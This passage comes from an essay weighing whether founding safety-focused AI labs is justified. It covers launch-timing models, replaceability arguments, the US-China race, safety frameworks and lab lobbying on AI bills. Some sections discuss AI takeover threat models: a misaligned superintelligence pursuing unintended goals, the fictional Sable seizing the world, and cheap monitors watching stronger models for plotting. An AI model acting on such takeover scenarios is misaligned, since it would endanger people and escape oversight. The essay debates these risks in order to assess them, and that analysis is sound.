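If safety research is very slow, waiting usually gains too little to be worth the deaths in the meantime. If it is very fast, a short wait is enough. In the middle case, with a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year, people should wait 9.4 years and then launch, when the risk is still nearly 19%.

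These waits are probably too short even if one accepts Bostrom's moral assumptions. His constant death rate of one person in 40 a year implies about 200 million deaths a year, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million. The actual rate is lower because most people alive today are far from old age. If it stayed constant, people following the same formula would wait until the risk was about 6%, although the rate would rise somewhat as they aged.

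Bostrom's more detailed models treat building the system and deploying it as separate stages. He expects safety research to go fastest just after a very capable system exists, when researchers can study it directly. He therefore advises developers to move quickly towards the capability, then be ready to pause for a few months or years before using it fully, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This advice suits a careful frontier lab rather well, provided the lab has time to pause once it has built the system, but Bostrom thought the leading developer in 2026 was only a few months ahead.

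In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* accelerationist and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is 58, and on Bostrom's account older people generally have more to gain from an early launch, but he is more worried that AI will kill him before he turns 65. Bostrom did warn readers of the paper's forum version that he had left out important factors and might never write the planned companion analysis from the point of view of future generations. His 2003 paper suggests that this analysis would reach a very different conclusion.

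### How much risk extra wealth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) considers what people consume as well as how long they live. He imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of ending humanity, and asks how long people should let it run. He made up the risk figure and chose the growth rate to give AI the benefit of the doubt.

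Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. Each further year of AI is worth the risk as long as that multiple is below the growth rate divided by the annual risk, which here is 10% ÷ 1% = 10. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying, so the multiple rises, and they should stop when it reaches 10.

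How soon that happens depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls:

- Suppose each doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount. The multiple then rises with the natural logarithm of consumption, so it goes from 6 to 10 when consumption has grown *e*⁴ times, or about 55-fold. That takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction is 1 − *e*^(−0.4), about one in three.
- Suppose each doubling improves life by only half as much as the one before. If *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's, the value of a year of life is now 7*c* − 1. This reaches 10 when *c* is about 1.57, after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%.

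If the annual risk is 2%, people should not start at all under either assumption, because they already value a year of life at six times consumption, which is above the limit now that it has dropped to five.

Under the second assumption, even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better than an average American's is now. If the economy would otherwise stand still, that improvement would justify at most a one-in-seven risk of extinction. Ordinary growth would deliver some of it anyway, so Jones puts the limit at about 7%. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises to about 30%, because the value of additional years of life diminishes more slowly than that of additional wealth.

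On these more cautious assumptions, the case for taking large risks depends on medicine and hardly at all on wealth. Narayanan's point about clinical trials is therefore more important than it first appeared, because if even a superintelligence had to wait years for trials, an early launch would save fewer of the people now dying.

In Jones's model, the effect of giving more weight to the distant future depends on whether AI brings medical gains. Without them, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, as one would expect from Bostrom's 2003 paper. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%. This is because Jones compares using AI now with never using it, so refusing means giving up longer lives for every later generation. People who could wait for a safer version would not face that choice, and Jones accepts that delay may be best while the risk can still be reduced.

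In *'The AI Dilemma'*, Houlden (2024) extended the model to allow for pauses. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code. In the corrected version, pausing was the best choice in some cases where it had not been in the original. Models like these are useful for seeing which assumptions matter, but much less so for choosing a date.

### Moral assumptions that favour speed or caution

Counting only people alive today favours speed if AI would greatly extend their lives, but including future generations favours caution unless other threats to civilisation are growing faster than AI is becoming safer. Many people also think human extinction would be worse than the same number of separate deaths, because it would end everything people have built. Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the death of 10% of the population, but acknowledges that people who reject this equivalence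 would accept less risk.

Giving extra weight to the worst off usually favours speed. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a gamble and less time to wait for better odds. It favours waiting instead if one thinks that about 70 years is a full life and that further years add little, because the old would then gain little from an early launch while the young could lose decades. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks people undervalue extra years only when they imagine spending them in poor health. Aversion to risk also favours waiting, since few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them at once.

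None of these views gives a reason to favour a *careful* lab in particular. Someone who mainly wants the benefits early should support the fastest developer that is safe enough. If others will build the technology anyway, as the founders believe, a new lab can take credit only for how much sooner the benefits arrive. At 170,000 deaths a day, arriving one month sooner would save at most about five million lives, even if AI ended death altogether. That is around 0.06% of the world's population, so an extra extinction risk of 0.06 percentage points would cancel the gain. A lab's defenders also cannot count those lives as a benefit while arguing that the lab does not speed anything up.

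## Will someone else build it anyway, and does it matter who?

If others would have built AI anyway, a new lab can only take credit for doing it better than they would have. Altman's 2015 email to Musk had this form, with Google as the other builder. "Someone else will build it" sounds like a single forecast, but it contains three:

- Somebody will build transformative AI eventually.
- They will build it about as soon without the new lab as with it.
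- They will be more careless than the new lab, or do worse things with the result.

Whether AI will be built, when it will arrive and who will build it are separate questions, and evidence on one is not evidence on the others. In his 2014 book, Bostrom conjectured that unless scientific and technological effort more or less stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can give them. That may well be true of AI, but it doesn't establish when or by whom AI will be built.

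Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful lab would build transformative AI in 2035 at a 15% risk of catastrophe. Without that lab, a more careless company would build it in 2040. The company would run a 20% risk if it launched in 2035, but safety research cuts that risk by a tenth each year, so by 2040 it is 20% × 0.9⁵, or about 12%. The world is therefore safer without the careful lab, even though a more careless company builds the technology. On these figures, the lab helps only if it brings the date forward by less than about 2.7 years.

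The claim that the other builder would be worse also needs more support than it usually gets. OpenAI's founders feared DeepMind, whose leaders had reportedly accepted a lower price from Google partly because it promised them a safety board. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, which had a charitable mission. Neither rival was indifferent to safety, so the founders needed evidence about those particular people, not just a general suspicion that somebody reckless would turn up.

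### George and the keener chemist

Philosophers were arguing about this kind of reasoning long before AI labs existed. In 1973 Bernard Williams imagined George, a newly qualified chemist with poor health and small children, who can't find work. An older colleague can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research with far greater zeal.

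All three claims are true in George's case. The research will happen, it will happen at least as fast without him, and his replacement will be worse. Someone who judges actions only by their results should tell him to take the job, feed his family and hold the research back a little. Williams thought this advice left out something important, because George would spend his working life on what he most opposes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, much of Williams's work was an attempt to explain how moral theory can avoid alienating people from their deepest values.

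MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, puts more weight on results. He counts only the difference between what a person would do in a job and what their replacement would do. If a charity doctor saves ten lives a week and the next applicant would have saved nine, the doctor saves one extra life a week. The same calculation applies to harm. MacAskill is willing to grant that Williams is right about George, but he contrasts George with Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. People admire Schindler for this, and hardly anyone thinks he should have stayed out of the munitions business.

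George and Schindler are poor models for the founder of an AI lab, though, because each takes a position that somebody else would otherwise fill. A founder adds a new lab to the existing ones. Google, for example, did not close DeepMind when OpenAI opened. So MacAskill's subtraction suits an engineer who applies for a job at an existing lab much better than it suits the lab's founders.

George and Schindler also do good partly by doing their jobs badly. George would slow the weapons research down, and Schindler deliberately ran his factories less efficiently than another manager would have. A lab that wants influence at the frontier can't do this, because it has to be very good at building AI.

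### Glover on making no difference

Two years after Williams, Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, considered a scientist who admits that it would be better if his country did no research on chemical weapons, but says, truthfully, that someone else will take the job if he doesn't. Glover thought that consequences should settle such questions, so he couldn't tell the scientist to refuse merely to avoid taking part. He suspected that people who protect their integrity when doing so leaves others worse off care too much about their own virtue.

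He didn't think "What if everyone did that?" was a good reply either. The philosopher David Lyons had shown that the answer depends on how one describes "that". The results would be terrible if every biologist worked on chemical weapons, but not much would change if biologists took such jobs only when equally qualified people would otherwise take them. The second description is more detailed, and it fits the scientist's case.

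Glover put more trust in arguments from side effects. The scientist could look for useful research instead, which the other candidates for the weapons job probably wouldn't do. If he takes the job, he raises its standing among colleagues who respect him, and he will look like a hypocrite if he later campaigns against such work. If he refuses on principle, he does a little to change what other scientists find acceptable.

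These effects don't always decide the matter. Glover allowed that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to accept the job. But he thought a stand by someone as prominent as Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal. In 2015, Musk and Altman were much closer in prominence to Russell than to the obscure scientist. By founding a lab, they showed investors and students that even people frightened of AI thought building it was sensible.

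Glover also answered people who think their contribution is too small to count. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week their consciences trouble them, so each bandit takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls instead. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit decides he has harmed no one, but the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover concluded that where harm is a matter of degree, people are responsible for their fraction of it even when it is too small to detect.

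Labs can change when transformative AI arrives by small or large amounts. If six labs together brought it forward by three years, each would account for six months on average, though no one could show how much any single lab had contributed.

### Rotblat and a reason that expired

The physicist Joseph Rotblat had one of the strongest versions of the "someone else will" argument. He joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb and wanted the Allies to have one as a deterrent. In March 1944 he was shocked to hear General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year it became evident that the Germans had abandoned their bomb. Rotblat recalled in *Rotblat Account* that "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be", and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

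OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*, a US government history, describes Rotblat as the only wartime scientist at Los Alamos to leave for moral reasons. Fear of a German bomb had been the main motive for many of the others too, but almost none of them left when that fear ended. When Rotblat asked why they had stayed, the most common answer was scientific curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some were afraid of damaging their careers.

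The fear of a German bomb had also been out of date for some time. *Joseph Rotblat: a man of conscience in the nuclear age* quotes Rotblat as saying that he had doubted early on whether his presence was justified. He stayed because he couldn't rule out the Germans finding a shortcut, and only later learned that they had given up long before.

AI labs can see their commercial rivals much more clearly, because those rivals sell products. Nobody at Anthropic could believe that Google had abandoned AI, so the founders have had no moment like Rotblat's. The labs know much less about what foreign governments intend.

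A sound reason for building something doesn't determine what happens to it later. Philosophy Now's *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* makes this point about weapons designers, using the example of Leo Szilard, who worked from 1935 to 1942 to get research done on whether an atomic bomb was possible. An emergency may justify an invention, but the design remains after the emergency ends. Methods for training AI also last, and they spread when researchers publish them or change employers.

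### Technologies that people have held back

The researcher Katja Grace disputes the idea that nobody can hold AI back. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she argues that people pursue very few of the technologies open to them and have often delayed valuable ones over safety or ethical concerns. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Biologists organised a moratorium on early experiments with recombinant DNA and then agreed on rules for them. Without any explicit agreement, countries with very different cultures have mostly avoided cloning humans and editing babies' genes, and China imprisoned a man who had done such editing.

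Grace also thinks economic forces are weaker than people suppose. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, when bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn his discovery into a drug until 1939.

Penicillin illustrates the difference between claiming that someone else would eventually build AI and claiming that they would build it just as soon. Someone would almost certainly have developed penicillin eventually, yet eleven years went by before anyone did. Most of Grace's other examples are also delays rather than permanent bans, so they count mainly against the second claim. She argues that even a short delay is worth having because researchers would have more time to work on safety, and voters and governments would have time to change their minds.

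Her list is less convincing as a guide to how hard it would be to restrain AI. She doesn't estimate how much of each delay came from caution and how much from cost or lack of interest, and she concedes that some of the weapons she lists may not be very useful. None of her examples had nearly as much money behind it as AI has now.

But the founders helped bring that money in because they believed that nobody could stop AI. Predicting that AI can't be stopped changes what people do. If everyone who worries about AI decides that restraint is hopeless, few of them campaign for it and some of them start labs, which makes restraint harder. Grace finds it odd that people who are willing to try designing a safe superintelligence dismiss slowing AI down as too ambitious. In a 2023 essay for TIME, she added that talk of an arms race gives researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune a stronger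 justification for pressing ahead.

It may be true in 2026 that someone will build superintelligence whatever any one lab does, even if it was false in 2015. The industry's present state doesn't prove that the labs' founders were right to think AI unstoppable, because they helped make it so hard to stop.

### When every new lab gives the same reason

OpenAI's founders thought they would handle AI better than Google, and Anthropic's founders thought they would handle it better than OpenAI. Critics object that any group that trusts itself more than the current leader can use the same reasoning to start a lab, and that each new lab becomes another rival that the next group can cite as a reason to start its own.

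In the TIME essay, Grace imagines a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully. One person knows that sprinting may break the ice but is tempted to sprint anyway, because otherwise Bob might, and Bob would be less careful.

Defenders can reply that each new lab might be more careful than the last. If so, the frontier gets a better leader each time, and the latest founders' claim is no weaker because earlier founders said the same thing. This reply is fair but incomplete, because the earlier labs don't leave the frontier. Suppose each lab there has a 10% chance of taking a disastrous risk under pressure, independently of the others. With three labs, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. With six it is 47%. To offset the risk it adds, a new lab would have to make the others noticeably safer or push them out of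 the lead.

When founders estimate what difference their lab will make, they should also count the other labs it may inspire. OpenAI's effects, for example, include Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded. OpenAI's founders could hardly have predicted that in 2015, but Anthropic's founders had much less excuse for overlooking the possibility, since they had just left one lab to start another.

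### The rivalry with China

Many people think that China weakens the case for slowing AI. Grace reports the writer Scott Alexander's objection that a campaign to slow AI would mostly slow the United States and its most careful companies. The rest of the world would then depend on the competence and values of whoever kept going.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, makes a particularly forceful version of this argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, which authoritarian states could use for conquest abroad and total control at home. He also thinks democracies need a healthy lead to have any room for safety, because in a tight race each side would abandon caution for fear of the other.

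This argument combines several claims that people seldom examine separately. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that advocates of racing commonly assume China would race regardless of what the United States does. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States could, by racing, create the competitor it cites as its reason to race. Chinese leaders could still change their minds or hide their intentions, and Rotblat's experience shows how hard it is to judge a foreign project from outside.

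It is also unclear what winning would achieve. Alexander points out in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that even if Thomas Edison won the electricity race, his descendants do not rule the world, and every developed country has electricity. The argument for racing therefore holds only if AI is much more decisive than an ordinary transformative technology. Even then, a lead may not last. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, argues in *Contain and verify* that getting powerful AI first is not enough, because China could still build a dangerous system afterwards. The United States would need some way to prevent that or to check what China was building.

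The race to build AI becomes more dangerous as the winner's advantage becomes more decisive. Rendall and colleagues warn that the United States might lose the race, that a country afraid of falling permanently behind might start a war, and that both countries might lose control of the AI itself, leaving neither government with anything to win. Grace notes that if only fear of China keeps the United States from restraining AI, Chinese leaders are in an excellent position to propose that both countries slow down. In one of her simple games, where building AI carries an even chance of doom, each side does best by copying the other, so mutual restraint is stable if each can trust the other to keep to it.

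Even someone who accepts Aschenbrenner's whole argument doesn't yet have a reason to found a mission-led lab. The United States already had strong AI companies when OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Another lab helps the country stay ahead of China mainly by speeding up American AI, which is what critics fear. If American labs also race each other, they use up the lead that Aschenbrenner wants to save for caution.

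The rivalry with China also gives a lab little reason to skimp on safety. Alexander estimates in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that safety measures affect the race so little that it is unclear whether they help or hurt. Chinese competition does make it harder to believe that anyone could stop AI for good without an agreement that included China. It is much weaker evidence that one more American lab would make no difference to when transformative AI arrives.

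### When a careful builder makes a difference

Even if someone will build transformative AI anyway, a careful lab is pointless unless its care changes the result, and that depends on how hard AI is to make safe. Anthropic has described optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios, and a careful lab would have a different role in each.

In the optimistic scenario, existing safety methods are already largely enough. These include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to criticise its own answers using written principles. Catastrophic accidents are then unlikely whoever builds the AI, and the main dangers are deliberate misuse, lost jobs and shifts in power between countries.

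In the intermediate scenario, where the problem is hard but solvable, Anthropic would try to find safe training methods and spread them to others. At the easier end, it expects to make progress by improving methods like Constitutional AI. At the harder end, it would rely more on interpretability research, which tries to work out what is happening inside a model.

In the pessimistic scenario, where making advanced AI safe is essentially impossible, Anthropic would try to warn the world against building it. If making it safe were only nearly impossible, Anthropic suggests that the world might halt AI progress while researchers worked on safety.

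The table gives invented risks of catastrophe for each scenario.

| Scenario | Risk with a careless builder | Risk with a careful builder | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 2% | 1% | 1 |
| Intermediate | 40% | 15% | 25 |
| Pessimistic | 95% | 94% | 1 |

According to one employee, the average view inside Anthropic is that the three scenarios are roughly equally likely. If that is right, a careful builder lowers the risk by nine points on average, with almost all of the reduction coming from the intermediate scenario. Someone who thinks alignment is easy and someone who thinks it is hopeless should therefore both expect a safety-focused lab to do little to prevent accidents, though for opposite reasons.

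The builder can matter in other ways. If alignment is easy, the AI will do what its owners want, so it matters a great deal who they are and what they want. OpenAI's founders worried about this when they wrote about an "AGI dictatorship". In the pessimistic scenario, a careful lab helps only if it is willing to stop and to persuade others to stop. The small difference in the table depends on the careful lab building the AI anyway.

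A lab may not know which scenario it is in. Anthropic warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, and concludes that it should act as though the situation may be pessimistic until it has sufficient evidence to the contrary. That rule is demanding for a company that keeps training stronger models, because it would expect to see well-behaved models in either case.

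### "If anyone builds it"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that the builder's care makes no difference. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they write that if any group anywhere builds superintelligence with methods and understanding like today's, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They agree with the labs that somebody will eventually build it if nothing changes. They want an international treaty to monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down research that could lead to superintelligence.

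Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, sets out the case for AI doom as follows. Engineers shape an AI system's behaviour by adjusting billions of numbers that nobody can interpret, rather than by writing it line by line. Training a system to succeed at hard tasks also trains it to pursue goals, which may differ from the ones its makers intended. Evolution, for example, selected people for survival and reproduction, but they ended up craving ice cream. The conclusion is that a superintelligence with strange goals would have little use for people and would easily defeat them.

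Yudkowsky and Soares compare preventing an early superintelligence from killing everyone to building a space probe, whose faults may show up only after launch, when no one can reach it to repair them. They argue that engineers can safely test only systems too weak to kill everyone, so no matter how careful a lab is, its tests will not cover a system that could.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that *p* and *q* in the earlier test are practically equal. If so, a lab gains nothing by taking the lead, and any extra speed or competition it causes only does harm.

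Kraus thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's case depends on questions they haven't settled. One is whether alignment is as hard as they claim. Unlike evolution, AI development has engineers who can stop it, test the results and change the process. They may also be able to use AI to speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve the problem would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people couldn't tell its good proposals from its bad ones. Kraus finds it hard to rule out systems that are capable enough to help and behave well enough not to kill anyone.

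He also doubts that a misaligned AI would necessarily win. Companies could protect their models from theft, biology labs could tighten their security, and cheap AI systems could watch the more powerful ones for signs of plotting. If capabilities grow gradually, engineers can use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sharp break between systems that are safe to study and systems that could kill everyone, but Kraus says they don't clearly explain why.

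Yudkowsky and Soares's book includes a story about an AI called Sable, which can solve the Riemann hypothesis when its training ends and later takes over the world. Kraus objected in December 2025 that it seemed implausible for a world with such capable AI to have no real safety testing or meaningful AI regulation. Eleven months later, people used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and no takeover followed. This suggests that AI can pass some spectacular milestones while people still have time to study it. It hardly refutes Yudkowsky and Soares, though, because their claim is about systems that are better than people at almost every mental task.

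Critics with a stake in AI development have been harsher. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) call the stories of doom unfalsifiable in the title of their paper, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, and say that their own critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world. Yudkowsky's confidence is unusual. He once put a journalist's chance of being killed by AI at 99.5%, while the median machine-learning researcher in a survey that Grace cites put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5–10%. Alexander, in his *Book Review*, says that most people in AI safety, himself included, are uncertain and confused.

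Most of Kraus's replies describe precautions, such as testing, guarding and monitoring models, that a careless lab might not take. So if Kraus is right, it matters who builds superintelligence, although a law that forced every lab to take the same precautions would make it matter less.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument can matter even to a founder who isn't convinced by it. In the first invented case in the earlier table, the lab had a one-in-four chance of leading, and it cut the risk of catastrophe by eight points if it led and added two points if it didn't. If there is more than a one-in-four chance that a builder's care makes no difference, and trailing still adds two points, then founding that lab makes catastrophe more likely.

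## What a lab at the frontier can do that outsiders cannot

The lab in that example could do good only by taking the lead. Defenders of mission-led labs usually go further and claim that a careful lab can make its rivals safer even while one of them is ahead.

A lab at the frontier has influence only when other people act differently because of it, or know something they wouldn't otherwise have known. A company could train superb models, send its chief executive to every summit and sign the same pledges as its competitors without changing what anyone else does or knows. Influence can also be harmful, as when a lab persuades a governor to reject a sensible law.

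A frontier lab might have more influence than a university or a charity in four ways. It can study models nobody else has, set an example that other companies follow, carry weight with lawmakers, and give warnings that people take seriously.

### Research on models nobody else has

Besides its worry that the most serious problems may appear only near human level, Anthropic gave three more reasons in 2023 why safety researchers need the largest models:

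- Some safety methods don't work on small models. One is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge who is right.
- Researchers need to learn how problems and remedies change as models grow, because the systems they worry about most don't exist yet.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence will probably have to come from large models.

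The point about methods is weaker now, because anyone can download models far more capable than those Anthropic had in 2023, so a university can study methods such as debate without founding a company. But researchers looking for new problems, or for evidence of danger, need the newest models, which still belong to a few labs.

A result from July 2026 shows how useful access to a restricted model can be. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used Claude Mythos Preview, which had been released only to a restricted group, to attack HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that was designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate to become a US government standard. *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it after reviewing the results.

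That is influence in the full sense, because people outside the lab learned something and changed what they were doing. They could also check the result easily. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers the secret keys. But the research was about what AI can do to other people's security, so researchers can learn little from it about how to make AI itself behave.

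In an exchange closer to alignment research, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 for misalignment and other faults that their own tests might have missed (Bloomberg Law, *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety*, 2025). Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own Claude models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 easier to misuse (The Decoder, *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*). Anthropic deserves some trust for publishing a result that flatters its main rival. However, the models were already public, so a well-equipped outsider could probably have done much of the same work.

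Outsiders already do much of this work, largely on terms the labs set. METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic drew on internal evidence, but Anthropic then redacted most of the best of it. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute ran the models with their safeguards off, which presumably required OpenAI's cooperation. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models before release under agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

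Safety researchers need access to frontier models, but they don't necessarily need to own a lab. If a law gave independent researchers the same access as Anthropic's own staff, much of this part of the case for a mission-led lab would disappear. Until then, outsiders depend on labs being willing to let them in. A careful lab may be more willing than most, although Elon Musk's xAI, which independent graders rate among the worst on safety, has also agreed to CAISI's tests.

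### Safety frameworks and who copied them

A frontier safety framework is a company's published plan for deciding when a model has become dangerous and what to do about it. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), OpenAI and Google DeepMind had their own by May 2024, when sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish frameworks. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one.

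METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that all twelve safety plans include safeguards for released models, and eleven cover protecting a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Nine give conditions for holding back a release, and eight give conditions for halting development.

It is hard to say how much credit Anthropic deserves. The idea came from a nonprofit, and a summit of governments drew promises from the companies that hadn't yet acted. But a competitor's working policy is harder to dismiss as impractical than a nonprofit's proposal, and two of Anthropic's main rivals followed it within eight months, though they may have been planning something similar anyway.

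Companies can also copy a document without copying the behaviour it describes. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, asked seven experts to grade nine leading developers on 37 indicators. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic scored 2.66 out of 4, a C+, ahead of OpenAI at 2.28 and Google DeepMind at 2.01. Three companies failed, including xAI. xAI has published a framework, but the reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no procedure linking its danger thresholds to release decisions.

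The French company Mistral promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework, but METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists it among the companies without one.

The Future of Life Institute said even the best frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. No company got more than a C− on "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling very advanced AI. Fortune (2025) reported that they had all received Ds and Fs in the previous edition.

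These grades are the opinions of a panel that isn't neutral. One reviewer founded Encode, a campaign group that sponsored a California bill Anthropic supported. Still, the ranking gives defenders some support, because the three labs at the top are the ones whose founders worried about safety from the start, and some of that concern seems to have lasted. The ranking is much weaker evidence that their example improves the other labs, since the bottom three remain far behind.

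### Laws the labs backed and opposed

Legislators who want to regulate AI will hear that their rules are unworkable. A leading developer can help them by saying publicly that it can comply. OpenAI and Anthropic have both had this kind of influence and have often used it on opposite sides of the debate.

| Bill | What it would do | Anthropic | OpenAI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Impose safety duties, including the ability to shut a model down | Sought changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Objected | Vetoed |
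| California SB 53 (2025) | Make large developers publish and follow a safety framework | Supported it | Came round late | Became law |
| Illinois SB 3444 (2026) | Shield developers from liability for many catastrophes | Opposed it | Supported it | Experts thought it unlikely to pass |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Require outside evaluation of models | Supported it | Supported it | Approved |

Anthropic's response to SB 1047 is the hardest part of its record for admirers to defend. In July 2024 Anthropic asked the bill's author to replace "pre-harm enforcement", in which the state can act before anything has gone wrong, with deterrence, which relies on penalties afterward. Deterrence works poorly for a disaster that would bankrupt the company, and not at all if nobody survived to sue. In August Anthropic (2024) told the governor that legislators had adopted many of its amendments but left out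 many others, and that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", although it wasn't certain. OpenAI said that the federal government should regulate AI and that the bill created legal uncertainty, according to Nidumolu at Reuters. The governor vetoed the bill that September.

Anthropic helped to soften a strong bill and then gave it lukewarm support. The bill did not become law, though Anthropic's defenders can say that softening it improved its chances.

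California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists Anthropic as the only frontier developer among the bill's supporters. OpenAI supported it only after it was fairly clear that it would pass, according to Gizmodo's *The OpenAI-Anthropic Cold War Comes to Illinois*. Before passing the bill, legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, a trivial sum for companies of this size.

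Anthropic (2025) said the law would formalise practices that it and other labs already followed. Formalising them is a real benefit, because a company can drop a voluntary practice whenever it likes, and the leading labs did retreat from their pledges to pause. Anthropic later explained that under the law developers' commitments to transparency "can't be abandoned quietly" (quoted in Wu, 2025, *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law*).

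A modest law can also keep later laws from going further. When New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which was tougher than California's law, OpenAI pressed Governor Kathy Hochul to match California's law rather than exceed it, according to Terms.Law (2026). Hochul persuaded lawmakers to weaken the reporting rules and the penalties, according to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. She may have had her own reasons, but she could point to California's weaker law, which Anthropic had championed.

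OpenAI and Anthropic clashed openly over an Illinois bill, SB 3444. OpenAI supported the bill, under which a developer with a published safety plan would not be liable if its AI killed 100 or more people or did over $1 billion of damage, unless the developer had acted intentionally or recklessly. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes the law professor Gabriel Weil, who called this approach "pretty indefensible". Anthropic's spokesman called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". OpenAI replied that the bill would reduce serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology.

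In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safety rules. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reports that a rival group, Leading the Future, planned to spend $125 million that year on candidates who prefer lighter regulation.

David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Companies that capture a regulator usually want rules that burden smaller competitors, but SB 53 exempts smaller companies, so the accusation does not fit that law well.

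A more serious doubt comes from CSIS, which compared nine sets of rules and proposals and found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while more modest ones that matched the industry's existing practice had become law. Anthropic's model proposal was among the lightest of the nine, and the only one without security requirements. The labs' good practice may have made these laws possible, or legislators may have been able to pass only what the labs were already willing to accept. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, and the Illinois law on outside evaluation is the best sign so far that the labs will accept more.

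OpenAI is also a mission-led lab. Its founders promised in 2015 to put a good outcome for everyone above their own interests, and eleven years later it was lobbying for protection from liability in a catastrophe. Founding a lab creates a powerful political influence, but the founders can't be sure how it will be used.

### Warnings that people believe

Frontier labs see some dangers before outsiders do because they have the models first. Bad news about those models could drive away the labs' customers and investors, so people have some reason to believe the labs when they report it.

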